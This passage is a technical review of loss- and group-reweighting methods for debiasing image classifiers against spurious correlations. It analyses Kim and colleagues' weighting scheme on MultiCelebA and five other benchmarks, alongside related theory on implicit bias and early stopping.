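By contrast, many debiasing methods that do not use group labels treat a low loss as a sign that an example is bias-guiding, and give more weight to examples with a high loss.

Learning from Failure, an early example from 2020, trains two networks side by side, one of them deliberately biased. It scores each example by its relative difficulty, which is its loss in the biased network divided by the sum of its losses in the two networks. Bias-conflicting examples tend to have high scores because the biased network gets them wrong, so the method gives them more weight when training the second network.

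This works only if the biased network does not memorise the exceptions. The method therefore trains it with a different loss, called generalised cross-entropy. Ahn, Kim and Yun (2022), in *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-Sample Gradient*, use the same loss in their own method and write it as

$$\frac{1 - p^{\alpha}}{\alpha},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the right label and they set $\alpha$ to 0.7. Its gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^{\alpha}$. This factor is 0.93 for an example with $p = 0.9$, but only 0.04 for one with $p = 0.01$. Examples that the network already gets badly wrong have very little effect on it, so it keeps relying on the shortcut and their loss stays high.

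Ahn and colleagues then sample each example in proportion to the length of its gradient in the biased network. On coloured digits where only 0.5% of the images broke the link between digit and colour, this gave 96.9% accuracy on unbiased test data, compared with 60.9% for ordinary training and 91.4% for Learning from Failure. They treat a long gradient as a sign of a bias-conflicting example, whereas MGDA tends to favour groups with short gradients. They assume that the data contain no wrong labels, which would also produce long gradients.

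The timing of the measurement also matters. Just Train Twice, another method without group labels, trains a network once, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on those. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, point out that this depends on how long the first round lasts. The network gets nearly every example wrong if the round is too short, so almost the whole training set receives more weight, and it fits every example, including the exceptions, if the round is too long, which leaves none to reweight.

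Measuring the loss on examples that the network did not train on avoids the problem of timing. In *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2023) train a network with ERM on 80% of the data and compute its loss on the other 20%. They use correctly classified images with a low loss to stand in for the majority groups and misclassified images with a high loss to stand in for the minority, then retrain the network's last layer on equal numbers of each. The abstract and overview describe the selection of images this way, but the method section gives the reverse.

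Ghaznavi and colleagues found that the signal depends on the strength of the spurious correlation. When the background matched the bird in 95% of Waterbirds images, selecting images by loss gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 67.5% for random selection from the same sets of correctly and incorrectly classified images. When it matched in only 70%, selecting by loss gave 79.7%, below the 84.4% of the original ERM network. They suggest that when the correlation is weak, the network often misclassifies images for reasons unrelated to the background.

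None of this contradicts the observation that Kim and colleagues made, because the losses come from networks trained in different ways and measured on different data:

| Training | Data used to measure the loss | What a low loss usually means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM, before the network fits the exceptions | Training | The examples are bias-guiding |
| ERM, after the network fits everything | Training | Very little, since every loss is close to zero |
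| Equal group weights, after many repeats of the small groups | Training | The group is small and memorised, or easy |
| Any of these | Held-out | The network does well on such examples, often because they are bias-guiding |

Applying either reading in the wrong setting would boost the wrong examples. Boosting low-loss examples early in ERM training would strengthen the shortcut. Once balanced sampling has made the network memorise CC, boosting high-loss groups would take weight away from CC.

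Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice train without group labels, so they use the loss to infer which examples break the correlation. Kim and colleagues already know from the group labels which images belong to CC, so they could raise its weight without looking at the loss. The loss is useful to them only if it shows how much weight a group needs at each point in training.

### When to trust the signal, and how to check it

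A low training loss is a reasonable sign of a small, overfitted group when the following conditions hold:

- **Training repeats the small groups.** Group-balanced sampling or heavy upweighting is needed to reverse the order of the losses that ERM produces.
- **The network has fitted the small groups but not yet everything else.** Earlier, the small groups can still have the highest losses. Later, all the losses are close to zero, and the differences between them may come down to chance.
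- **The network has the capacity to memorise.** Strong regularisation can prevent this, although a strong ℓ2 penalty did not work as intended in the experiments on MultiCelebA.
- **No large group is easy.** This is hardest to satisfy when a shortcut is much simpler than the real task, so that the network keeps using it even with equal group weights.
- **The labels are about equally reliable and predictable in every group.** Otherwise a group's loss partly reflects the quality or difficulty of its labels.

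A practitioner can test most of this by comparing training loss with held-out loss. Before training, they set aside some images from each group. They then train with fixed equal weights and compute both losses for every group at regular intervals, using the same version of the network and no random changes to the images. If the group with the lowest training loss also has the highest held-out loss for most of the run, low training loss identifies the right group to boost. If that group's held-out loss is low too, the group is simply easy. If the small groups have the highest training losses, the network has not fitted them yet, and boosting groups with low loss would hinder it from doing so.

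Anyone who uses a validation set with group labels to choose settings, as Kim and colleagues do, already has the held-out images for this comparison. Without such a set, the images must come from the training data, and the smallest group, CC, has few to spare. Setting aside a fifth of CC would leave 120 images for training and 30 for the check. If the losses on individual images have a standard deviation of 1, the average over 30 images has a standard error of 0.18, which is too large to detect a modest difference between groups. Training five networks, each without a different fifth of CC, and combining their held-out losses would reduce the standard error to about 0.08, but would take five times as much computation.

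An easier test can show how much repetition alone lowers the training loss. One takes 150 random images out of GG and treats them as a fifth group, sampled as often as the others. These images are no harder or easier than the rest of GG, so any large difference between the two training losses must come from repetition. If the loss on the 150 images falls far below the loss on the rest of GG, CC's low training loss is no evidence that the network has learned to recognise cheekbones in CC. If the two losses stay close together, repetition is causing little memorisation, and a low loss on CC more likely means the network has learned the group properly.

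## Whether extra weight helps a group the model already fits

If CC, the smallest group in MultiCelebA, has the lowest training loss because the network has memorised it, giving CC more weight may not make the network more accurate on new images from the group. The weight multiplies a training loss that is already close to zero, and if training continues long enough, the weights may hardly affect what a large network learns. Extra weight can still help in several ways, but most work only if the network has not yet fitted CC completely.

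### A large weight on a small gradient

An example's influence on training is proportional to its weight times its error, where the error is one minus the probability the network gives the right label. If that probability is 0.99 on CC images and 0.90 on all others, the errors are 0.01 and 0.10. With equal group weights, CC contributes 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025 and each of the other groups contributes 0.025. If CC's weight doubles to 0.5, each other group has a weight of 1/6, and the contributions become 0.005 and 0.017. CC still has less influence than any other group. To match them, it would need ten times their weight, or a hundred times if its probability rose to 0.999 while theirs stayed at 0.90.

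The network can also lower the remaining loss just by scaling up its scores. Doubling them all raises a probability of 0.99 to 0.9999 but doesn't change the label the network chooses for any image, in the training set or outside it.

Extra weight may also deepen the memorisation. In the linear model from the previous section, doubling CC's weight doubles the push towards the noise features in each CC image. If the core feature is equally strong in every image, the total push towards it falls from 0.0775 to 0.055, because weight moves from groups with large errors to a group with small ones. The model then memorises CC faster and learns the core feature more slowly.

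### Where gradient descent ends up

For linear classifiers, theory goes further and shows that the weights eventually stop mattering. Let the classifier compute a score $\theta \cdot x$ for an input $x$ with label $y = \pm 1$. The example's margin is $y\,\theta \cdot x$, which is positive if the classifier is right. The data are separable if some $\theta$ gives every training example a positive margin. Among classifiers of length one, the maximum-margin solution is the one whose smallest margin is largest:

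$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert = 1}\; \min_i\; y_i\, \theta \cdot x_i.$$

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that gradient descent on the weighted loss approaches the direction of $\theta^*$ for any weights that stay between two positive bounds. This holds when the data are separable, the step size is constant and small enough, and the loss falls exponentially as the margin grows, as the logistic loss does.

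The reason is that no finite $\theta$ minimises the loss on separable data. A longer $\theta$ always gives a lower loss, so the parameters and the margins keep growing. For an example with weight $c_i$ and a large margin $m_i$, the weighted loss is about

$$c_i\, e^{-m_i} = e^{-(m_i - \log c_i)}.$$

Equal group weights give each CC image 112 times the weight it has under ERM, which therefore has the same effect as reducing its margin by log 112, or 4.7. This reduction is large when margins are around 5 and negligible when they are around 1,000.

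This convergence is very slow. Xu and colleagues' bound on the distance from $\theta^*$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so halving its value at a thousand steps would take a million steps. The constant in the bound depends on the weights and is smallest when they favour the examples with the smallest margins. Boosting a group with low loss instead favours examples with large margins. Whether slower convergence is harmful depends on whether $\theta^*$ is a good classifier.

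The result for neural networks is weaker. Xu and colleagues assume that the network separates the data, that multiplying all its parameters by a constant multiplies its output by a power of that constant, and that an ℓ2 penalty shrinks towards zero. Under these assumptions, the smallest margin, adjusted for the length of the parameter vector, approaches its largest possible value for any bounded weights. Networks trained with different weights may still make different predictions, and standard image networks with bias terms do not meet the assumptions. Xu and colleagues also conjecture that weights learned together with the model lose their effect, and in a small experiment the learned weights converged to a constant. That experiment kept the weights within fixed bounds, whereas Kim and colleagues' softmax weights can come arbitrarily close to zero.

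The effect of the weights also fades in practical networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relationship to that number. The result was the same when they deliberately mislabelled 5% of the training images.

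However, the effect disappeared slowly. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model, to detect paraphrases, the predictions under extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle, although people usually train this model for three or four. In a residual network, the same general type that Kim and colleagues use, some effect remained after 1,000 passes. It disappeared only when Byrd and Lipton removed batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales the network's internal signals. These experiments weighted whole classes and had no deliberate shortcut, so they do not measure how weights affect accuracy on a small group that breaks a spurious correlation.

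### When the maximum-margin solution uses the shortcut

The loss of influence matters most if the solution that training approaches is a bad one for small groups. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) analysed this in a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. The maximum-margin solution is equivalent to the shortest $\theta$ that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, and memorising an example adds to the length. A model that uses only the spurious feature has to memorise the $n_{\min}$ examples that break the correlation. A model that uses only the core feature, which is noisier, has to memorise a constant fraction of all $n$ examples. If $\sigma^2$ is the typical squared length of an example's noise features, then for some positive constants $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_3$,

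$$\lVert\theta_{\text{spurious}}\rVert^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \lVert\theta_{\text{core}}\rVert^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2}.$$

The first inequality implies that a shortcut solution of at most this length exists. When $n_{\min}$ is much smaller than $n$, this solution is shorter than any that avoids the shortcut. The example weights do not appear in either expression.

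Sagawa and colleagues (2020) prove that the maximum-margin classifier can get at least two-thirds of its worst group wrong. Their theorem requires a very clean spurious feature, enough noise features, and at least 2,000 of every 2,001 training examples to fit the correlation. Without noise features, a reweighted model can keep the worst-group error below one quarter in the limit of infinite data. MultiCelebA is less extreme, since 4.7% of its images break the gender correlation.

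Their experiments show the same pattern in less extreme data. Besides the CelebA networks described earlier, they trained a reweighted linear classifier on Waterbirds, using random features computed from a fixed image network. With 90 features, the worst-group error was 17.7% in training and 26.6% on test data. Models with enough features to fit every training image had a worst-group test error of at least 42.4%. In simulated data, the error rose from 28.5% for the best small model to about 55% for the largest ones.

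Subsampling reversed the trend, so larger models did better. A large network trained on a balanced subset of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1%, about ten points lower than the best reweighted network, with almost the same average error. Discarding majority examples reduces $n$ in the inequalities above, but reweighting does not. Similarly, Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples of one class shifted the network's predictions towards the other class, and that weighting the loss to compensate did not shift them back.

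These results are a strong argument against relying on weights if training continues until the network fits every training example, but they do not show that the weights were useless on MultiCelebA. Accuracy on CC was 19.0% with ERM and 78.4% with group-balanced sampling and equal weights. In the linear theory, repeating an example affects the final solution no more than weighting it does, so a difference of nearly 60 points suggests that training ended well before the limit the theory describes. Kim and colleagues also started from a network pre-trained on other images and used early stopping.

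### What weights change before then

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) analyse how weights affect the order in which a network learns. Their model has several large classes and the same number of small ones, and each large class has $R$ times as many examples as a small one. Every training example has its own trainable feature vector, and a shared matrix turns these vectors into scores. The loss is the squared difference between the scores and the labels, which lets them solve for the whole course of training.

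The model has to learn three kinds of distinction: between large classes, between large and small classes, and between small classes. The time it needs for each is inversely proportional to a singular value of the matrix of labels, a number that reflects how much of the data the distinction accounts for. This number is $\sqrt{R}$ times as large for distinctions between large classes as for those between small ones. Let $T_{\text{first}}$ and $T_{\text{last}}$ be the times at which the model learns the first and the last of the three. Without weights,

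$$\frac{T_{\text{last}} - T_{\text{first}}}{T_{\text{first}}} = \sqrt{R} - 1.$$

If each class has a weight inversely proportional to the square root of its size, the right side becomes

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{R+1}}{\sqrt{R}+1} - 1,$$

which is never more than $\sqrt{2} - 1$, or 0.41. For $R = 10$, the delay falls from 2.16 to 0.13. The model fits the labels perfectly in the end with or without weights, so the only difference is in the timing.

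Zhao and Thrampoulidis saw similar behaviour in a small network trained on 100 images each of two handwritten digits and 10 each of two others. With the ordinary loss, the network distinguished the common digits from each other by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the rare digits from each other only by step 183. With weights, it improved on all three distinctions together by about step 70. The weights also made accuracy on new images of the rare digits rise much earlier.

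This answers the claim that weights have no effect, but it is little evidence about a group the network has already fitted, because the benefit comes from speeding up classes the network would otherwise learn last. Kim and colleagues start from equal group weights, which correspond to dividing by group size rather than its square root. In the same equations, dividing by class size would reverse the order, and the network would learn distinctions between small classes $\sqrt{R}$ times sooner than those between large ones. Any further weight on the small classes would increase that gap. The equations also give every training example its own features, so they cannot separate learning a class from memorising its examples. Zhao and Thrampoulidis leave the theory of test performance to future work.

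### Less weight for the other groups

The weights add up to one, so raising CC's weight also lowers the weights of the other groups. This can help even if CC's own gradient is small, because GG and GC pull the network towards the gender shortcut.

The linear model shows how much this can matter. Suppose gender and the core feature are equally strong in every image. The push towards the core feature is the sum of the four groups' weighted errors. Gender gives the right answer in GG and GC and the wrong one in CG and CC, so the push towards the gender shortcut is the weighted error of the first two groups minus that of the last two. The table uses the same errors as before, 0.01 for CC and 0.10 for each of the other groups.

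| CC's weight | Weight of each other group | Push towards core feature | Push towards gender | Gender push relative to core push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.078 | 0.023 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.055 | 0.012 | 0.21 |
| 0.77 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, the model still moves towards the gender shortcut because CC has almost stopped counteracting it. Giving CC more weight restores the balance. The model then learns the core feature more slowly, but a larger share of what it learns is useful on new images. By symmetry, the same holds for age. Above a CC weight of 0.77, the model would start to use gender in the opposite direction.

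This effect depends on CC's small remaining error. If that error were zero, the gender push would be one third of the core push regardless of CC's weight. Raising the weight would then shrink every useful gradient by the same factor, like a smaller step size. The method therefore needs the network to fit CC well enough that CC's training loss is lower than the other groups', but not so well that CC's weight no longer matters. Early stopping can keep training within this range. Raising CC's weight also slows training, which offsets some of the benefit if training ends after a fixed number of steps.

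### Regularisation and the vector-scaling loss

An ℓ2 penalty can also keep the weights effective by stopping the parameters from growing without limit. The margins then stay moderate, so a constant such as 4.7 continues to matter. Byrd and Lipton found that an ℓ2 penalty restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout did not. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training but does not penalise large parameters.

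They object that the effect of a given set of weights then depends on the strength of the penalty, and that nobody has a principled way to choose the two together. Xu and colleagues add that a penalty strong enough to restore the weights' effect also changes the margins, so it may not improve accuracy on new data. The Group DRO experiments described earlier show that combining weights with a penalty can work well on data with one spurious correlation. On MultiCelebA, however, a strong penalty did not have the desired effect.

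A different solution is to change the loss so that group weights still matter at the end of training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis credit Kini and colleagues with the observation that reweighting works in large models if it acts on the logits, the network's raw scores, and not on the loss. The vector-scaling loss that Kini and colleagues proposed in 2021 does this. With two labels, the loss on an example in group $g$ with margin $m$ is

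$$\omega_g \log\left(1 + e^{\iota_g}\, e^{-\Delta_g m}\right).$$

Here $\omega_g$ is an ordinary weight, $\iota_g$ shifts the margin by a constant and $\Delta_g$ multiplies it. The first two lose their influence as margins grow, for the reason given above, but the multiplier does not. On separable data, a linear classifier trained with this loss approaches the direction of the shortest $\theta$ that satisfies

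$$y_i\,\theta \cdot x_i \ge \frac{1}{\Delta_g} \quad \text{for every example } i \text{ in group } g.$$

If $\Delta_g$ is 0.5 for CC and 1 for the other groups, CC images need twice the margin of the others.

The multiplier also makes a fitted group's gradient vanish more slowly. A CC image whose right label has a probability of 0.99 has a margin of 4.6. Halving this margin lowers the probability to 0.91, so the error used in the gradient is 0.09 instead of 0.01. The gradient is also multiplied by $\Delta_g = 0.5$, so overall it is about 4.6 times as large as under the ordinary loss with the same weight.

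A larger required margin could in principle increase memorisation further, but in the linear analysis above it also makes the shortcut less favourable, because a model that uses the shortcut must memorise every minority example with that margin. If the multiplier for the minority is small enough, training can favour the core feature instead. Ordinary weights cannot change the final solution in this way. Kim and colleagues use the ordinary loss, so their method depends on the weights' effect before training ends.

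### Flat minima

Kim and colleagues give another reason why their weights should improve generalisation. They argue that the gradient term in the loss for the weights guides the network towards a flat minimum, where small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss. They measure the curvature of the loss by the trace of $H$, its matrix of second derivatives, and cite earlier studies that report better generalisation from flatter minima.

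The idea comes from Li and Gong, whose method for translation is called Curvature Aware Task Scaling (CATS). Their concern was that training on one language can undo what a network has learned about another. Suppose the parameters are at a minimum of language 1's loss $L_1$, with second derivatives $H_1$, and a step $\delta$ that helps language 2 moves them away. The loss on language 1 then rises by about

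$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H_1\, \delta,$$

so the damage is smaller where the curvature is low. Upsampling the small languages did not solve the problem reliably. On a collection of translated talks, it made the network overfit small languages, while on a more unbalanced news dataset it helped them but left the network underfitting the largest one.

CATS instead chooses language weights that shorten the combined gradient, using the alternating updates described earlier. The table gives its average BLEU scores on OPUS-100, a benchmark covering about a hundred languages. BLEU measures the overlap between a machine translation and a human one, and higher is better.

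| Training | Small languages (under 100,000 sentence pairs) | Medium languages | Large languages (at least 1 million pairs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling in proportion to size | 16.4 | 22.8 | 22.1 |
| Upsampling small languages | 26.8 | 24.6 | 18.9 |
| CATS | 28.1 | 26.0 | 19.9 |

CATS scores higher than upsampling for all three sizes of language. On the news data, its gain over upsampling is 2.2 points for the small languages. The paper says that CATS does not sacrifice the large languages, but they score 2.2 points lower with it than with proportional sampling.

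Li and Gong also measured curvature while training on Russian and Belarusian, and found that CATS reduced it. They have evidence that CATS lowered curvature and improved translations, but not that the lower curvature caused the improvement. In one experiment on the translated talks, CATS raised the average for small languages from 22.8 to 23.6, but 0.3 of this gain came from removing the trainable parameters of layer normalisation, another component that rescales internal signals.

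In Appendix A.5, Kim and colleagues test whether their method has the same effect on curvature. They multiply the gradient term by a constant $c$, train with several values of $c$ and track the curvature. Smaller values led to higher curvature. They conclude that minimising the gradient term helps the model generalise.

The experiment does not support that conclusion well, because it reports no test accuracy or generalisation gap for the different values of $c$. In a separate comparison, removing the gradient term, which amounts to setting $c$ to zero, lowered unbiased accuracy by more than five points. But removing the term also changes the weights throughout training, so the full method's higher accuracy need not come from lower curvature.

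A short combined gradient also does not imply low curvature. For the loss $\frac{1}{2}k\theta^2$, the gradient at the minimum is zero whether the curvature $k$ is 1 or 1,000. To link gradients to curvature, Li and Gong rely on the Fisher information, which averages the squared gradients of individual examples. Two examples with gradients of +1 and −1 have an average squared gradient of 1, but their combined gradient is zero.

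If the test measured the curvature of the weighted training loss, some of the reduction could come from the change in weights alone, without any change in the network. The second derivative of the loss with respect to the difference between the two logits is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the right label. This is 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$ and 0.09 at $p = 0.90$, so moving weight to a group the network already fits can lower the curvature of the weighted loss.

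Even a real change in curvature may have no effect on predictions. Consider a network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, trained with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(ab - 1)^2$. The solutions $a = b = 1$ and $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$ give the same output for every input, but the trace of the second derivatives, $a^2 + b^2$, is 2 for the first and about 100 for the second. Lower curvature may still go with better generalisation among similarly trained networks, but it cannot replace a measurement on new data. A more direct test would vary $c$ and measure, at each value, the generalisation gap of CC, the group whose overfitting the method is meant to reduce.

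## What the benchmark experiments show

Kim and colleagues compared their method with other debiasing methods on six image datasets. Their method had the highest main score on five and tied for the highest on the sixth, with margins of up to nearly seven points. They also ran an experiment on MultiCelebA that varied only the rule for setting the weights. Most of the gain came from the gradient term, which the method takes from MGDA. When boosting groups with low loss was the only rule, it did worse than equal weights.

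### Datasets, networks and tuning

Three of the datasets have two spurious attributes and three have one.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious attributes | Network | Data used for tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiCelebA | High cheekbones | Gender, age | ResNet18 | Validation |
| UrbanCars | Urban or country car | Background, nearby object | ResNet50 | Validation |
| Multi-Color MNIST | Digit | Left and right background colours | Three-layer network | Test |
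| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | ResNet50 | Validation |
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | ResNet50 | Validation |
| BFFHQ (face photographs) | Age | Gender | ResNet18 | Test |

On four datasets, Kim and colleagues chose the settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on the validation data. On the other two, they followed earlier studies and made these choices by unbiased accuracy on the test data, which makes those scores too high. They ran each experiment with three random seeds and report the mean and standard deviation, except on UrbanCars, where they give no standard deviation.

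Their method also has more settings to tune than simple baselines. The search space has nine values for each of two learning rates, five strengths of weight decay (an ℓ2 penalty) and four update periods, which gives 1,620 combinations. Plain upweighting has only one learning rate and the weight decay to tune, which gives 45 combinations. They do not say how many of these they tried for each method.

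In their 2023 workshop paper, Kim and colleagues report a chosen weight decay of 1 for MultiCelebA, the largest value in their search. Sagawa and colleagues used the same nominal value as their strong penalty on Waterbirds. So the method, which is meant to cope with overfitting where regularisation fails, was itself strongly regularised, at least nominally. The actual effect also depends on the learning rate. At 0.0002, the penalty alone would shrink the parameters by about 26% over 1,500 steps.

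### Results on MultiCelebA

The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the methods that use group labels and train the whole network. LISA trains on blends of two images, for example two with the same label but different attributes. The last column gives the lowest accuracy in any group and comes from the workshop paper, which reports the same runs for these methods. Its values are below all four group accuracies, so they must be for the eight finer groups defined by label, gender and age.

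| Method | GG | GC | CG | CC | Unbiased | Worst of eight groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upsampling | 79.8 | 81.0 | 76.7 | 75.6 | 78.3 ± 0.8 | 71.5 ± 2.0 |
| Upweighting | 79.0 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 78.7 | 79.4 ± 3.4 | 73.5 ± 4.2 |
| Group DRO | 81.2 | 81.2 | 76.7 | 74.6 | 78.4 ± 0.7 | 71.6 ± 1.1 |
| Subsampling | 77.1 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 78.0 | 77.7 ± 0.6 | 69.6 ± 0.7 |
| LISA | 82.8 | 83.2 | 79.8 | 77.6 | 80.9 ± 0.2 | 72.8 ± 1.5 |
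| Full method | 82.4 | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 82.9 ± 0.2 | 77.9 ± 0.2 |

The full method beats LISA by 2.0 points in unbiased accuracy and by 5.0 points on CC. Both methods varied by only 0.2 points in unbiased accuracy, so luck with the random seeds is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The lead of 4.5 points over Group DRO is also much larger than the spread. The lead of 3.5 points over upweighting is less certain, because upweighting varied so much between runs. (The workshop paper prints 81.2% for upweighting, but its four group accuracies average 79.4%, the figure in the later paper.)

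Upweighting also scored 1.0 point higher than Group DRO, but its spread was 3.4 points, so this difference is too small to need an explanation.

Subsampling did surprisingly well, coming within a point of Group DRO with only 320 training images. Learning from Failure reached 75.8% without group labels. Retraining only the last layer of an ERM network on balanced data gave 62.5%, but only 28.5% on CC. Kim and colleagues conclude that the features an ERM network learns are not good enough when there are several biases.

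They also tested the trained models against spurious attributes that the methods had no labels for. With an open mouth as a third attribute, accuracy on the group that conflicts with all three was 70.0% for their full method, 65.8% for subsampling and 61.4% for Group DRO. With smiling as a fourth, accuracy on the group that conflicts with all four was 43.1% for their full method, 29.6% for Group DRO and 6.0% for ERM. Their method did better than the others here, but it probably still relies on shortcuts that it had no labels for. Its 43.1% is below the 50% that guessing would give if they averaged over the two labels as before.

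### Results on the other five datasets

The scores below are CC accuracy on UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, and unbiased accuracy on Multi-Color MNIST and BFFHQ, all in per cent.

| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO | Best other method | Full method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UrbanCars | 28.4 | 80.0 | 75.2 | 80.8 (LISA) | 87.6 |
| Multi-Color MNIST | 74.2 ± 1.1 | 77.6 ± 1.0 | 78.7 ± 2.7 | 78.1 ± 1.4 (upsampling) | 80.0 ± 2.0 |
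| Waterbirds | 63.7 ± 1.9 | 88.0 ± 1.3 | 89.9 ± 0.6 | 90.2 ± 0.8 (last-layer retraining) | 91.8 ± 0.3 |
| CelebA | 47.8 ± 3.7 | 83.3 ± 2.8 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 89.8 ± 1.3 (SSA) | 89.8 ± 1.3 |
| BFFHQ | 56.2 ± 0.4 | not reported | 85.1 ± 0.9 | 75.0 ± 0.5 (SelecMix) | 85.7 ± 0.3 |

The margin is widest on UrbanCars, at 6.8 points over LISA. No spread is reported for these results, but *Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 75.7% for Group DRO on this dataset, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If the other methods vary about as much, the lead is probably real. The leading method has a lower in-distribution accuracy, 91.8% compared with 94.6% for LISA.

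On Waterbirds the method beats Group DRO by 1.9 points, but Sagawa and colleagues reached 91.4% with Group DRO after tuning its correction for group size, which would reduce the lead to 0.4 points. On CelebA the method ties with SSA, another debiasing method, and its 0.9-point lead over Group DRO is smaller than either method's standard deviation.

The method's lead on Multi-Color MNIST is also within the spread, and Group DRO scored higher on CC, at 52.3% against 48.1%. As explained earlier, low loss should be a poor guide here to which group most needs more weight, yet the full method scored 11 points higher on CC than upweighting did. Nobody has run the method on this dataset with one of its terms removed, so it is unclear whether the loss term helped or the gradient term compensated for it.

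On BFFHQ, the lead over Group DRO is only 0.6 points, and the choice of stopping point can matter far more than that. In *BiasEdit*, Seo, Park and colleagues (2026) trained several methods on a version of BFFHQ with no bias-conflicting images. They chose the stopping point either by accuracy on validation data as biased as the training data or by accuracy on bias-conflicting test images. For one method, DeNetDM, using the test images raised the average of bias-guiding and bias-conflicting accuracy from 74.1% to 80.5%. Kim and colleagues may have given Group DRO the same advantage, which would cancel much of the effect, but a lead of 0.6 points on data used for tuning is still weak evidence.

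The BFFHQ scores may be accuracy on bias-conflicting images alone rather than unbiased accuracy. If ERM gets about 99% of bias-guiding images right, an unbiased accuracy of 56.2% would mean it gets only 13% of bias-conflicting images right. Seo and colleagues measured 38% on bias-conflicting images with ordinary training, even though their training set contained none. They also note that earlier studies reported only bias-conflicting accuracy on this dataset.

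### Which part of the weight rule helps

To test the weight rule, Kim and colleagues kept the four groups of MultiCelebA and changed only how the weights are set. They tried fixed equal weights, each of the method's two terms alone, and two multi-task learning methods, GradNorm and MoCo. GradNorm adjusts the weights so that the model learns the tasks at similar rates, and MoCo is a relative of MGDA that smooths its gradient estimates over time.

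| Weight rule | GG | GC | CG | CC | Unbiased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed equal weights | 79.6 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 78.4 | 79.2 ± 1.4 |
| Loss term alone | 76.4 | 77.8 | 77.1 | 78.0 | 77.3 ± 0.6 |
| Gradient term alone (MGDA) | 81.6 | 85.1 | 80.1 | 82.3 | 82.3 ± 0.4 |
| GradNorm | 85.9 | 86.9 | 78.1 | 76.6 | 81.9 ± 0.6 |
| MoCo | 81.7 | 81.8 | 77.2 | 74.9 | 78.9 ± 1.5 |
| Both terms (full method) | 82.4 | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 82.9 ± 0.2 |

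The full method gains 3.7 points over equal weights, and MGDA alone gains 3.1. The loss term, which directly boosts groups with low loss, loses 1.9 points when used alone but adds 0.6 when combined with MGDA.

Each rule has only three runs, so small differences could easily be due to chance. The next table gives approximate 95% intervals for the main differences. These were calculated from the reported means and standard deviations using Welch's method, which allows the two sets of runs to have different spreads.

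| Comparison | Difference in unbiased accuracy | Approximate 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method minus equal weights | +3.7 | 0.3 to 7.1 |
| MGDA alone minus equal weights | +3.1 | −0.1 to 6.3 |
| Full method minus MGDA alone | +0.6 | −0.2 to 1.4 |
| Loss term alone minus equal weights | −1.9 | −4.9 to 1.1 |
| MGDA alone minus loss term alone | +5.0 | 3.8 to 6.2 |

The clearest result is that MGDA works better than the loss term. The full method probably beats equal weights, though the gain could be much smaller or larger than 3.7 points. The data are not enough to tell whether adding the loss term to MGDA helps, or whether the loss term alone is worse than equal weights. These intervals cover only the variation between runs, not differences in tuning or between datasets, and the experiment used a single dataset.

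The loss term might still make training more stable. The standard deviation of CC accuracy is 3.2 points with MGDA alone and 1.0 with both terms. But each standard deviation comes from only three runs, so a ratio this large can easily arise by chance.

Compared with equal weights, the full method gains 4.2 points on CC and 5.1 on GC, which already had the highest accuracy, so its benefit is not specific to CC. GradNorm comes within a point of the full method on average but scores 6.0 points lower on CC. MoCo is designed to find much the same direction as MGDA but does no better than equal weights, so how an algorithm estimates gradients and updates the weights seems to matter as much as the principle it is based on.

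The update period also shifts accuracy between groups. Kim and colleagues raised it from 1 to 30 steps, also adjusting the step size for the weights. Unbiased accuracy stayed between 82.7% and 83.0%, but accuracy on CC rose from 80.8% to 85.0% and accuracy on GG fell from 84.2% to 79.3%. At a period of 30, GG is the worst of the four groups and CC the best, which is unexpected for a method that protects whichever group is worst.

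### Two readings of the loss term

The two papers agree that the loss term alone does worse than equal weights, but they disagree about the term's preference for groups with small training losses. In 2023, Kim and colleagues blamed this preference for the worse result, writing that it "runs counter to the goal of debiased training". In 2024, Kim and colleagues presented it as a benefit, because CC, the group with the smallest training loss, does worst on test data.

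If the 2024 paper's interpretation is right, the loss term alone should improve accuracy on CC, but it did not in either paper. In the 2024 paper, CC accuracy was 78.0% with the loss term and 78.4% with equal weights. In the 2023 paper, it was 79.0% with the loss term and 79.7% with equal weights. The premise that CC has the lowest test accuracy has only weak support in the 2024 results, and the 2023 results contradict it, because CC had the highest accuracy of the four groups with equal weights, three points above GG.

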